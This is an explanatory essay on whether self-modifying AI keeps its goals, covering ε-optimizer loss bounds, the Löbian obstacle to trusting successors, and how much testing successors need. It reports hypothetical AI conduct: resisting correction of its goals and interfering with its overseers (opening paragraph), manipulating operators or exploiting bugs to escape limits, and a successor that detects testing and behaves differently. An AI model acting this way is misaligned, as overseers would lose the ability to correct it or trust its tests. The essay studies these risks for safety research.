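A realistic agent may protect its goals too well, because it will resist its designers' attempts to fix a mistake in its utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that such an agent also has an incentive to interfere with the people who set and enforce its goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a realistic agent is supposed to learn what people value by changing its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. One way around this would be a fixed utility function that refers to whatever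 people turn out to value, so that learning changes only the AI's beliefs about how to satisfy it.

### An agent that is almost optimal

Tětek and colleagues keep the model but drop the condition that the agent always finds the best action. Their ε-optimizer is an agent whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, its expected utility is at least 99.99 out of a possible 100. This figure includes the results of all its later rewrites, because they follow from its first choice.

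One might expect such an agent to stay almost optimal. Tětek and colleagues prove that it need not, and the argument is short:

1. Let δ (delta) be the utility that the agent can expect to lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. Count it from step t, as people living at that time would.
2. Seen from the first step, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^(t−1) × δ.
3. The agent could have done everything the same until step t and then acted optimally, which would have gained it exactly that amount. An ε-optimizer can't miss out on more than ε, so γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε.
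4. It follows that δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The loss also can't exceed 1/(1−γ), the most that any agent can collect.

The loss from step t onwards is therefore at most the smaller of

ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1−γ)

The first of these grows exponentially with time. The table gives the limit for ε = 0.01.

| Step t | Largest possible loss if γ = 0.99 (out of 100) | Largest possible loss if γ = 0.9 (out of 10) |
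|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 31 | 0.014 | 0.24 |
| 67 | 0.019 | 10 |
| 301 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 601 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 918 | 100 | 10 |

With γ = 0.99, the limit reaches the maximum loss of 100 after about 917 steps. With γ = 0.9, it reaches the maximum of 10 after about 67 steps.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to these limits, which shows that the limits matter. If such an agent ran a town's water supply, it would supply every household for 917 days and then shut off the water for good. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the first version of the AI calculates the loss from the shutdown as 0.00994, which is within its tolerance of 0.01, even though residents have no water from day 918 onward.

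Making the first version more accurate extends the guarantee only a little. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about 229 steps at γ = 0.99 and 22 steps at γ = 0.9. For the guarantee to last 10,000 steps at γ = 0.99, ε would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁴². Making the agent more patient, by raising γ, helps much more. At γ = 0.999 the maximum is 1,000, and an agent that starts within 0.1 of it (the same proportional accuracy as ε = 0.01 at γ = 0.99) has about 9,200 steps before the limit allows a total loss.

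The limit also applies only to the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose the AI has a one in 10,000 chance of receiving a particular signal on the first day, and that if it does, it switches to a policy that never supplies water again. If γ is 0.99, the loss is 99 in the rare case but less than 0.01 on average. An ε-optimizer can therefore, in rare cases, fail completely from the second day onwards.

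### Errors in goals, beliefs and discounting

An agent can also be imperfect because it optimizes perfectly for slightly wrong goals. Suppose its utility function is never off by more than ε in any one step. It can then misjudge the total value of a policy by at most ε/(1−γ). In the worst case, it overrates the policy it chooses by that amount and underrates the best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most

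2ε/(1−γ)

For ε = 0.01, this is 2 out of 100 if γ is 0.99, and 0.2 out of 10 if γ is 0.9. The limit doesn't contain t, so the loss doesn't grow with t. Theorem 16 applies to a perfect optimizer with a slightly wrong goal, so the optimizer preserves that goal, including its errors.

For the utility function, ε is an error per step, but for the ε-optimizer it is a total over the whole future. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent with the wrong goal can lose up to 2 from the start. The ε-optimizer can lose only 0.01 at first, but the limit on its loss overtakes the other agent's after about 528 steps.

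Errors in goals can still do harm. The result requires the utility function to be nearly right in every possible situation, including strange ones that an AI could bring about. Yudkowsky's smiley-face AI gives a worthless outcome a high score, so its ε is close to 1 and the formula does not rule out losing everything.

For wrong beliefs, Tětek and colleagues prove a limit of

2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε))

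Here ε is the largest error in the probability of anything that might happen at the next step. This limit doesn't grow with time either, but it can be very large. For ε = 0.01, it is 1.7 out of 10 if γ is 0.9, and 99.5 out of 100 if γ is 0.99. An AI with a long horizon relies on long chains of predictions, so its errors add up. With an error of one percent at each step, the probability that the actual course of events differs from the predicted one can be 63 percent after 100 steps.

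In a version of their example, the AI has to choose between two pumps. One never fails, and the other has a 2 percent chance per day of breaking down for good. The AI thinks both have a 1 percent chance, so it sees no difference and picks the bad one. With γ = 0.99, it loses about two thirds of what it could have achieved.

The wrong discount factor can be just as harmful. An AI with a factor of 0.9 values the first seven days at 5.2 and all later days together at 4.8, so it would give up everything after the first week for one perfect week. If people's factor is 0.99, the paper's formula gives a largest possible loss of about 87 out of 100. Again, the loss doesn't grow, because the AI is equally impatient at every step.

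Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with imperfect knowledge than for agents with imperfect optimization. This is right if the danger is that an agent's behavior gets worse over time. But an AI that loses almost everything at the start would hardly be reassuring, even if it got no worse afterward.

The reassuring part of the result also does not cover the most important kind of wrong belief, a mistake about the successor itself. In the model, the agent's beliefs are only about how the environment responds, and it always knows exactly which policy it is choosing. An AI that misjudges its successor's code violates that condition, so the theorem does not rule out its performance getting worse with each generation.

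### What self-modification adds

The AI that shuts off the water on day 918 doesn't need to rewrite itself to do so, because an unchanging program with a calendar could do the same. More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that for every policy that modifies itself, there is a fixed policy that takes the same actions in the world and has the same value.

Self-modification is to blame in Tětek and colleagues' analysis because they require less of an agent that can modify itself. They assume that an agent that never modifies itself stays within ε of the best possible at every step, whereas a self-modifying agent has to meet this standard only at the start.

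The difference arises because the rewrite removes a check that would have caught the problem. Suppose the AI's first version would choose almost optimally in any situation. If it stayed in charge, it would reconsider the shutdown on day 2. The shutdown would then be a day closer, so the loss from it would have risen from 0.00994 to 0.01004, just over the tolerance of 0.01, and the first version would have to change the plan. But if it hands over control on day 1 to a successor that follows the plan blindly, that successor won't reconsider it on day 2.

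This also shows that a single rewrite on the first day is enough to break the guarantee, even without small errors piling up over many rewrites. The loss looks small when the AI approves the rewrite because it is still far away, and it grows as it gets closer.

If every later version must also be within ε of the best possible, measured by the original utility function, the exponential growth disappears. The loss from any step onwards is then at most 0.01. If the AI leaves the same share of households without water every day, that share can be at most one in 10,000.

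This standard is demanding because it counts the mistakes of all a version's successors as well as its own. A weaker rule would limit the loss from each version's own decision to 0.01, leaving aside what later versions do. The total loss is then at most 0.01 × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which is 1 out of 100 if γ is 0.99. New mistakes at every step add up under this rule, but the limit on their total doesn't grow with time.

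Even the stricter standard overlooks damage that earlier versions have already done, because it compares each version with the best that is still possible at that point. Suppose the AI permanently cuts off water to about one household in a million every day. With γ = 0.99, the future loss from continuing to do this is just under 0.01, so every version passes. After a million days, nobody has water. The decline is linear rather than exponential, but an AI that takes many steps per day could reach that point quickly.

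The guarantee also depends on every version using the original utility function. Suppose each version optimizes perfectly for its own utility function, which differs from its predecessor's by at most 0.0001. After 100 generations, the difference from the original could reach 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 the loss could be 2 out of 100. After 5,000 generations, the loss could be total, even though each version could truthfully report that its successor has almost the same goals.

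### How much the worst case matters

Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent with imperfect optimization can deteriorate exponentially over time, but they state in the paper that not every such agent will. The agent in their example stays within its tolerance but uses that tolerance in the most harmful way possible. In slides about the work, they make the stronger claim that agents with imperfect optimization "deteriorate exponentially in time".

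They also calculate the loss when errors in goals or beliefs are random. Random errors do not cancel out. In simple examples, the average loss is within a factor of 4 of the worst case for goals and a factor of 16 for beliefs. They have no similar result for imperfect optimization, where the loss grows. They suspect that other realistic models of imperfection would lead to a similar exponential pattern in the long run, but this is still a guess.

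Real mistakes may be worse than random ones, because an AI with little time for checking will look first for the problems that matter most to it. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a failure on day 918 matters about a ten-thousandth as much to the AI as the same failure today, so it will hardly look for it. The flaws that survive will therefore tend to be those with distant consequences, even if the AI has no bad intentions.

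The slides call exponential discounting "the culprit". Without discounting, the bound does not grow. If an agent plans for a fixed number of steps and counts them all equally, a loss near the end matters as much as one at the start, so an agent within 0.01 of the best total can't lose more than 0.01 from any later step onwards. But a bounded agent may be unable to plan that far ahead, which is one reason people use discounting. Any other discounting rule, if applied the same way at every step, would make today's version of the agent disagree with tomorrow's about what to do, which would give it a reason to rewrite tomorrow's version.

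If people discount the future at the same rate as the AI, the AI has done nothing wrong by their standards, because they agreed at the start to a loss of 0.01 and lost no more than that. The theorem is worrying if the discount factor is just a computational shortcut, or if the people who will live at step t matter as much as those alive now.

Faster computation can make the problem worse. If the AI takes one step per day, 917 steps last about two and a half years. If it later takes ten steps per day and still discounts by 0.99 per step, they last only about three months. Unless engineers adjusted the discount factor whenever the AI became faster, each gain in speed would reduce the weight it gives to next year's outcomes.

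Both papers assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time. This makes Theorem 16 stronger, because an agent that does no harm with unlimited power to modify itself also does none with less. It also means that real agents may do better than the limit in the theorem about ε-optimizers, because an AI that can't change its own training or hand over control without permission has fewer ways to get rid of a good policy. But Tětek and colleagues warn that an AI might achieve much the same effect indirectly over a long time, for instance by manipulating the people who run it or exploiting bugs.

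They also assume that nobody corrects the AI from outside, and they see their result as a reason for more research on corrigibility. In the water example, a person who reviewed the AI's plan over a longer horizon could spot the shutdown years in advance.

### From ideal agents to a real friendly AI

Today's AI systems don't have a utility function that anyone could compare with the next version's. Their goals depend on training, written instructions and the text they have recently processed, so these goals can change in ways the theorems don't cover.

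*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents that traded stocks in a simulation with the goal of maximizing profit. Recent models generally resisted pressure to give up this goal, but they could still drift from it when they continued from a record of earlier behaviour. In one test, they took over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini. More explicit instructions helped some models, to varying degrees. Nobody had rewritten the agents, so a rule that only checks rewrites would have missed the change. A successor that inherits its predecessor's notes could also inherit its drift.

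When AI agents can edit their own goals, they don't clearly behave as Omohundro's argument predicts. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents started with different written values and, in some runs, could revise them every round. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores of the six groups was three times as large with fixed values as with editable ones. The agents' value statements also became longer and more specific to the task, according to a preliminary reading.

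That could mean that the agents gave up their original values for whatever helped them score well, or that they spelled out what those values required in practice, which Omohundro expects self-improving systems to do. The similar scores don't show which happened, because agents with different values may still find the same good solutions. The experiment is also small, with ten runs per variant on a single coding benchmark. But it shows that a written statement of values is not the same as a utility function that an agent uses to judge all changes, including changes to the statement itself.

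The theorems suggest that a friendly AI's good goals would motivate it to look for successors that share them, which is a large advantage over an AI that people have to force to be careful. But motivation is not enough if the AI can't tell which successors will keep serving those goals. Checking only that the next version is almost as good by the AI's current standards isn't safe if those standards discount the future, because a successor could pass that check and still cause a disaster far enough away.

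The AI would do better to require that every later version also meets the original standard, and to count permanent damage against all of them. If it knew that its estimates were unreliable, it might also refuse some rewrites that look slightly beneficial. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying whether such an agent would be more reluctant to modify itself. But they point out that a bounded agent can also make errors when reasoning about its own errors, so it would need some way to judge its limits more accurately than it judges everything else.

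## Proving that a successor is safe

An AI that tries to build successors that share its goals must check whether each candidate does. Tests cover only some of the situations a successor will face, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them, including those nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions are true.

### Reasoning about a smarter successor

An AI can't check that a smarter successor is safe by working out what it will do in every situation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by MIRI's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an AI able to predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The AI therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms, which Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The same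 problem arises even if the successor is merely faster, because the slower AI would need longer to simulate the successor's actions than the successor would take to perform them.

*Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win and would be good at it. A friendly AI would need similar knowledge about its successor's goals.

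Fallenstein and Soares focused on agents that use formal proofs because they considered formal proofs the best available model of such general reasoning. They thought it unlikely that real AI systems would base all their behaviour on proofs.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for an AI that proves its rewrites are good is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function, including the cost of computation. It switches to a new program once it has proved that

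expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the current code

Keeping the current code includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so if waiting for another rewrite had a higher expected utility, the machine couldn't prove that switching now is better. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is the best available choice according to the axioms, assuming they are consistent. But if the axioms describe a town's pipes incorrectly, the machine could prove that a rewrite is good, switch to it, and cut off the town's water.

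Finding the proofs is the main practical difficulty. Searching through all proofs in order of length takes exponentially more time as the proofs get longer. Schmidhuber's machine instead tries short programs that generate proofs. It gives each program w a share P(w) of its time, with smaller shares for longer programs. If w generates the right proof, the search takes roughly 1/P(w) times as long as running w alone.

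Suppose that these programs can use only ten different instructions, so a program with n instructions gets a share of 10⁻ⁿ. If the right program has 20 instructions and needs a million steps, the search takes about 10²⁶ steps, or about three years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. If the right program has 30 instructions, the search would take more than 30 billion years. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, so in theory the search is as efficient as possible up to a constant factor, but that factor can be so large that the machine never makes its first rewrite.

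Language models have weakened this objection because they can suggest proofs far more efficiently than a blind search. But the machine must still ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. Another problem would remain even with unlimited computation. The machine needs to know that its successor's proofs will be reliable before it approves the successor, because the successor will rely on them when it acts and when it approves further rewrites.

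### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent is one that approves successors built on the same principles as itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a parent and its child both use the same proof system T, for instance Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. They run a town's water supply, and an action counts as safe if no household loses its water. The child takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. To approve the child, the parent would reason as follows:

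1. The child's code shows that if the child takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, if the child takes an action, it is safe.

The parent can prove step 1 by reading the code. Step 2 seems harmless, since anyone who relies on T already believes it. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the parent from proving it in general. For any statement φ (phi):

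If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ. The parent can therefore prove step 2 for an action only if it can also prove directly that the action is safe. It would have to examine each of the child's possible actions in advance, which it can't do if the child is smarter. If T proved step 2 for an unsafe action, it would also prove, falsely, that the action is safe.

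The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.
2. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does so, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together, these two results give a proof of φ. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
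3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combined with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then φ".
4. But that is L itself, so T has proved L.
5. T can check this proof, so it proves "T proves L". By step 3, it then proves φ.

A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it can prove is true. A system that did so could prove any statement, including 0 = 1.

The parent can still approve a child that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₂ can trust a child that uses T₁, and that child can trust a grandchild that uses T. The grandchild can't approve any successor that uses T. Every rewrite lowers the system by one level, even if it changes nothing important.

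Starting at level one million would allow a million generations. Starting at an infinite level wouldn't remove the limit, because any descending sequence of such levels ends after finitely many steps. Systems at lower levels can also prove fewer theorems. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove that the player wins against hydras of any particular height, but only a stronger system such as T₁ can prove it for all heights at once.

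An AI that runs a water supply may never need to know about hydras, and a high enough starting level might be enough for any real process of self-improvement. Still, it is a bad sign that a parent can't approve an exact copy of itself. The copy is no more dangerous than the parent, so the failure must come from how the parent reasons.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains two constructions that let an agent approve successors without its proof system getting weaker than T, but both have odd side effects.

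One approach uses an endless series of formal systems, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each of which trusts the next. The simplest version fails because S₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in S₁ by raising all the indices by one. Since S₀ trusts S₁, it then trusts itself, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. A modified version avoids this by having Sₙ trust the next system only if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. A system can confirm this condition for any particular n by calculation, but it can't prove that the condition holds for every n, so it can't raise the indices of all its proofs.

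The drawback is that S₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that standard set theory is inconsistent. Mathematicians have good reason to think this is false. An AI that uses such a system could approve its successors, but it would hold this false belief and others that follow from it.

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown number k to the proof system. If k is above zero and the child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. The agent never finds out what k is, so it never knows that it can no longer trust its child's proofs. An outside observer can prove that the system stays consistent however large k is. But the agent itself gets only a conditional guarantee for a limited number of steps, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a real agent to believe in such a number.

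One plausible repair fails because it would let an AI approve any action, however harmful. It defines an action as acceptable if the action is safe, or if T proves that the action is acceptable. The definition implies that any action T proves acceptable is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable, including poisoning the water. The repair seems plausible because the definition appears to require a chain of proofs that eventually ends in a proof of safety.

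### Proofs of limited length

A real agent can only find proofs up to a certain length, which might let it avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. For any fixed limit, T can in principle prove, by checking every text up to that length, that none is a misleading proof. With 100 different symbols and a limit of 1,000 characters, however, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts to check, so the parent would want a general argument that works for every limit.

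Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that such an argument meets the same obstacle. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Suppose T proves, for all k:

If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold, provided the limit f(k) grows fast enough as k increases. For realistic proof checkers, Critch expects that f(k) only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k, so a limit of k characters would be more than enough.

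For example, p(k) could mean that a child that uses proofs of up to k characters never cuts off the water. The parent can't prove in general that short proofs of this claim are reliable unless it can also prove the claim itself for every large k. Limiting the length of proofs therefore doesn't give the parent an easy way to trust the child.

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Critch considers two programs that can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof of up to k characters that the other will cooperate, and defects otherwise. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both cooperate if k is large enough. This is surprising because each program's cooperation depends on the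 other's, which would seem to make both defect. None of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked initially gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

Both programs cooperate if k is large enough. A short proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by the bounded theorem, T proves that they do. Neither program can exploit the other, and the result extends to programs with different code. An AI and its successor might cooperate in this way even if their designs differ. But the AI could not learn from this whether its successor's goals are good, because two harmful programs can also cooperate.

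### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

In an online discussion of MIRI's research, a graduate student who had worked on AI and software verification doubted that a real AI would run into this obstacle. No method can decide every interesting question about every program, but engineers still verify many useful programs by choosing designs that are easy to check. An AI could do the same with its rewrites. For example, it could divide all states of the world into a finite number of groups, list every possible transition between them, and check that a rewrite leads to good results on every path. Or it could require that every rewrite come with a proof of safety.

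A defender of the research replied that this last rule causes the obstacle. People find the rule reassuring because they assume that whatever an AI proves to be safe is safe, and the AI must be able to assume the same about its successors' proofs. The first version can't study the design of the millionth, because a far smarter AI will design it using principles the first doesn't understand. Instead, it has to argue that the millionth version is safe because the version before it builds only safe successors, and so on back to the start.

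Another participant imagined an AI that bakes cakes in a box with a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module blocks every action that might press the button. The module would not have to block the AI from replacing a slow sorting algorithm in its code with a faster one, because the AI can prove that both algorithms always give the same output, without relying on anything its successor will prove. The obstacle matters for rewrites that give the successor new ways to decide what is safe. Ordinary checks may suffice if an AI can improve itself a great deal without such rewrites.

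The defender's case also depends on the number of rewrites. Suppose the student's brain were copied onto a computer and the copy could make billions of small changes to itself. The defender expected that the copy would either end up broken or with very different values, or refuse most of the changes because it couldn't be confident enough in them. The defender knew of no method except formal proof that could make the risk per change small enough.

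The student thought there was probably another form of reasoning, closer to how people think, that would be safe enough and not subject to Löb's theorem. The defender thought this was possible but unlikely, and admitted having no example of a realistic AI that runs into the obstacle, because nobody could yet write one down.

More recent work supports the student's view for changes that are easy to specify. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a system that can change the rules by which it runs programs. It accepts a change only if the proof checker Lean verifies a proof that existing programs will still give the same results. In one example, the system accepted a rule that made the previously meaningless expression "(2 3 4)" stand for 2 × 3 × 4. It rejected a rule that would have doubled every numerical result. The conditions for accepting changes can also change,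 but only with approval from the level above. Amin expects language models to propose changes along with the proofs, so that people need to trust only the checker.

This avoids the Löbian obstacle because no level has to prove its own soundness. But the requirement that existing programs still give the same results is precise, and nobody has found a similarly precise condition for good goals. Near-certainty about every rewrite is also less necessary if an AI improves in a few large steps, or if people can undo its mistakes. Some current self-modifying systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use tests instead of the proofs that the original Gödel machine required.

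### Trust without certainty

The other form of reasoning that the student hoped for might be probabilistic. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about what a system can prove, doesn't hold for probabilities. An agent can be 99 percent confident that its proofs are reliable without becoming able to prove everything. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note that Armstrong didn't show that such an agent would approve its successors, and they try to show this.

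Standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. A bounded agent doesn't, so it also needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to settle. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market. If a statement has a probability of 0.7, a bettor pays 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices must ensure that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

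The market can include bets on the agent's own future prices, so the agent can learn to trust its later beliefs without proving that they are correct. But this guarantee applies only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues warn that the agent's early beliefs can be almost anything. An AI that has to approve a successor today may not have had enough time to form good beliefs about it.

Trust also depends on how an agent makes decisions. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a coin. After heads, it asks an agent for $10. After tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that decides only after seeing heads would refuse to pay, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An agent that follows updateless decision theory does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance,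 so it pays and doesn't need the rewrite.

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to change that later self when given the chance. This is easy to prove for an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at the start. But such an agent works out all its future decisions in advance, which is unrealistic for the same reason that a parent can't predict a smarter child. They therefore also study an agent that decides one situation at a time, and prove that it never strictly prefers a rewrite that forces a particular action later. The proof requires several assumptions:

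- A rewrite fixes only one later action, which can't be another rewrite.
- The rewrite has no effect on utility except through the action it forces.
- The agent knows that its later self will use the same decision rule.
- The later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best overall plan.
- The agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best plan it could specify now.

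For example, the water AI could rewrite itself today so that it opens the northern valve in the next drought. Under these assumptions, it does at least as well by leaving the choice to its later self, even though it doesn't know what that choice will be.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The limit on rewrites is also severe, because recursive self-improvement involves replacing whole decision procedures. They expect some limit to remain even in better theorems, since an agent that changes itself permanently can't observe all the consequences in any finite time.

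*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to make the result more realistic by allowing the last assumption to be slightly wrong. Suppose, for example, that the agent expects its later choice to be worse than the best plan by at most 0.02. A rewrite can then look better than no rewrite by at most 0.02. The error doesn't grow, because the proof uses this assumption only once and no later step multiplies the gap. If the agent also makes small mistakes about which later action is best and about its own decision rule, the errors add up, so errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 would total at most 0.04.

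With further assumptions about how the agent learns, the average error over many decisions approaches zero, but serious errors can continue. Suppose a harmful rewrite looks better by 0.5 at every decision whose number is a perfect square (the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on). After a million decisions, the average error is only 0.0005, but the AI has had a thousand chances to adopt the rewrite, and adopting it once could be enough to ruin its goals.

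One version of the result also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of present and later actions, less and less often but without ever stopping. The agent can do this without permanently rewriting itself, by acting as the rewritten version would. But some actions cannot be undone, such as contaminating a town's only reservoir.

The claim that errors pass through without growing applies to the steps of a single proof, not to a series of generations, so it doesn't contradict Tětek and colleagues' finding that a slightly imperfect agent's losses can grow exponentially over time. The proof assumes that the agent uses the same set of prices before and after a rewrite. A successor that forms its own beliefs would have a different set, and how its predecessor should decide whether to trust it is an open question.

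## How much testing a successor needs, and what haste does to it

An AI that can't prove its successor safe can still test it. Tests always leave some risk, and an AI that rewrites itself many times takes that risk again with each rewrite. The amount of testing it needs therefore depends on how many rewrites it plans to make.

### How many tests are enough

As in the earlier example of a million changes to an AI's code, suppose that each rewrite independently puts the AI's good goals at risk and that nothing repairs the damage. If the risk is δ each time, the goals survive n rewrites with probability

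(1 − δ)ⁿ

If δ is 1 percent, they have a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. Raising that chance to 99 percent requires a δ of about 0.001 percent.

To show that δ is this small, the AI could test each successor in simulated trials that fairly sample the situations it will face, so that the successor fails a trial with the same probability δ as in real use. A successor with a δ of one in 100,000 passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − δ)ᴺ, which falls to 5 percent when N is about 3/δ, or 300,000. After 300,000 trials without a failure, the AI can therefore be 95 percent confident that δ is at most one in 100,000. If a trial takes a minute, one computer needs about seven months to test each successor, although many computers could share the work.

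At this level of confidence, a successor whose risk is just above the limit still passes one time in twenty. To be 95 percent confident about all 1,000 rewrites together, the AI needs nearly a million clean trials for each, only about three times as many as for a single rewrite. Lowering the risk itself requires a much larger increase, because a tenfold reduction in δ always takes ten times as many trials.

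The risk can fall with each generation. If it starts at 1 percent and falls tenfold each time, the total stays below 1.2 percent however many generations follow. But confirming this by trials alone would take 300 trials without a failure for the first generation and 300 billion for the tenth. The AI would need some other reason to believe that its rewrites were getting safer, such as a better understanding of its own design.

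In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) expects testing to be the most time-consuming part of self-improvement. The number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so Turchin thinks more complex AI will need exponentially more testing for hidden failures. This is too pessimistic if the AI can draw a fair sample of situations. The 300,000 trials are then enough for a successor of any complexity, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country, though complexity does make a fair sample harder to draw.

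### Showing that a successor is better

An AI also has to check that a rewrite is an improvement, and small improvements take many tests to confirm. Turchin gives the example of a chess programmer who recommended more than 10,000 games to test a program expected to play about 1 percent better than its predecessor. Even 10,000 games may be too few, because a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from an even score. If no games are drawn, it takes about 27,000 games for the same share of wins to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and half the improvement would take four times as many.

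A rewrite can also fix some failures while causing others. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Their rule accepts a rewrite only if the gain on tasks the agent used to fail outweighs the largest loss it might cause on the others. Suppose an agent fails 5 percent of its tasks, and the rule allows average performance on the other 95 percent to change by up to 0.02. The possible loss is then 0.019. If measurement errors add up to 0.03, a gain must exceed 0.049 for the rule to confirm an improvement, which is impossible once the agent's average score reaches about 0.95 out of 1.

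Cai and colleagues show that a different rule, which measures each candidate's actual losses, can exceed this ceiling. But the smaller the gain, the more evaluation it can still need. An AI that is already doing well at its task may therefore spend most of its testing time on its least valuable improvements.

Turchin points out that a much more intelligent successor can demonstrate its superiority quickly, but its intelligence also makes it harder to control. An AI in a hurry may therefore learn within a day that its successor is more capable and still have no good evidence about the successor's goals.

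### How clean tests can mislead

Suppose a successor that runs a town's water supply fails only in droughts, and none of the 300,000 trials includes one. If droughts occur on one day in a thousand, its real risk is 100 times the limit the trials seemed to establish. More trials of the same kind would not help. This problem gets worse as the AI improves, because a more capable successor can create situations that its predecessor never recorded.

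A capable successor might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Turchin suggests testing it in a simulation with several levels, so it can't be sure which environment is real, but acknowledges that this would be computationally difficult.

Even a test set that includes droughts may contain less evidence than its size suggests. If the AI makes 300,000 trials by slightly varying 1,000 basic situations, and a successor nearly always does equally well on all variations of a situation, the trials provide only about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. Passing them all would only show that the risk is below 0.3 percent. At a risk of 0.3 percent per rewrite, the goals would have a 5 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

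When the rewrites share a cause of failure, the goals may survive much longer than the formula suggests. Suppose the only danger is a 1 percent chance that the AI's checking program has a fatal blind spot. The goals then have a 99 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, compared with 0.004 percent if each rewrite carried an independent risk of 1 percent. But running the same program more often can't reduce this risk, so the AI needs a check that would fail for different reasons.

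Time limits can also cause a test to miss a loss of ability. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of rewrites in which the test score rises every time while true performance falls. In a small version with ten tasks, the original program can solve all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each rewrite makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After five rewrites, it scores 5 but can do only those five tasks.

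The check worked as designed at each step, and no program was trying to deceive it. An AI that shortens its tests to save time makes this kind of loss more likely. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. Nobody knows how much damage could build up between these longer tests if the proposed rewrites adapted to the schedule.

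They also prove that if candidates have no time limit, no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such check, someone could write a candidate that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. A time limit on candidates prevents this if the check takes longer to run than the limit allows. If the AI switched to a much faster check, a successor might be able to predict the verdict and exploit it. The theorem doesn't apply to checks that consult people.

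### Sharing out the risk between rewrites

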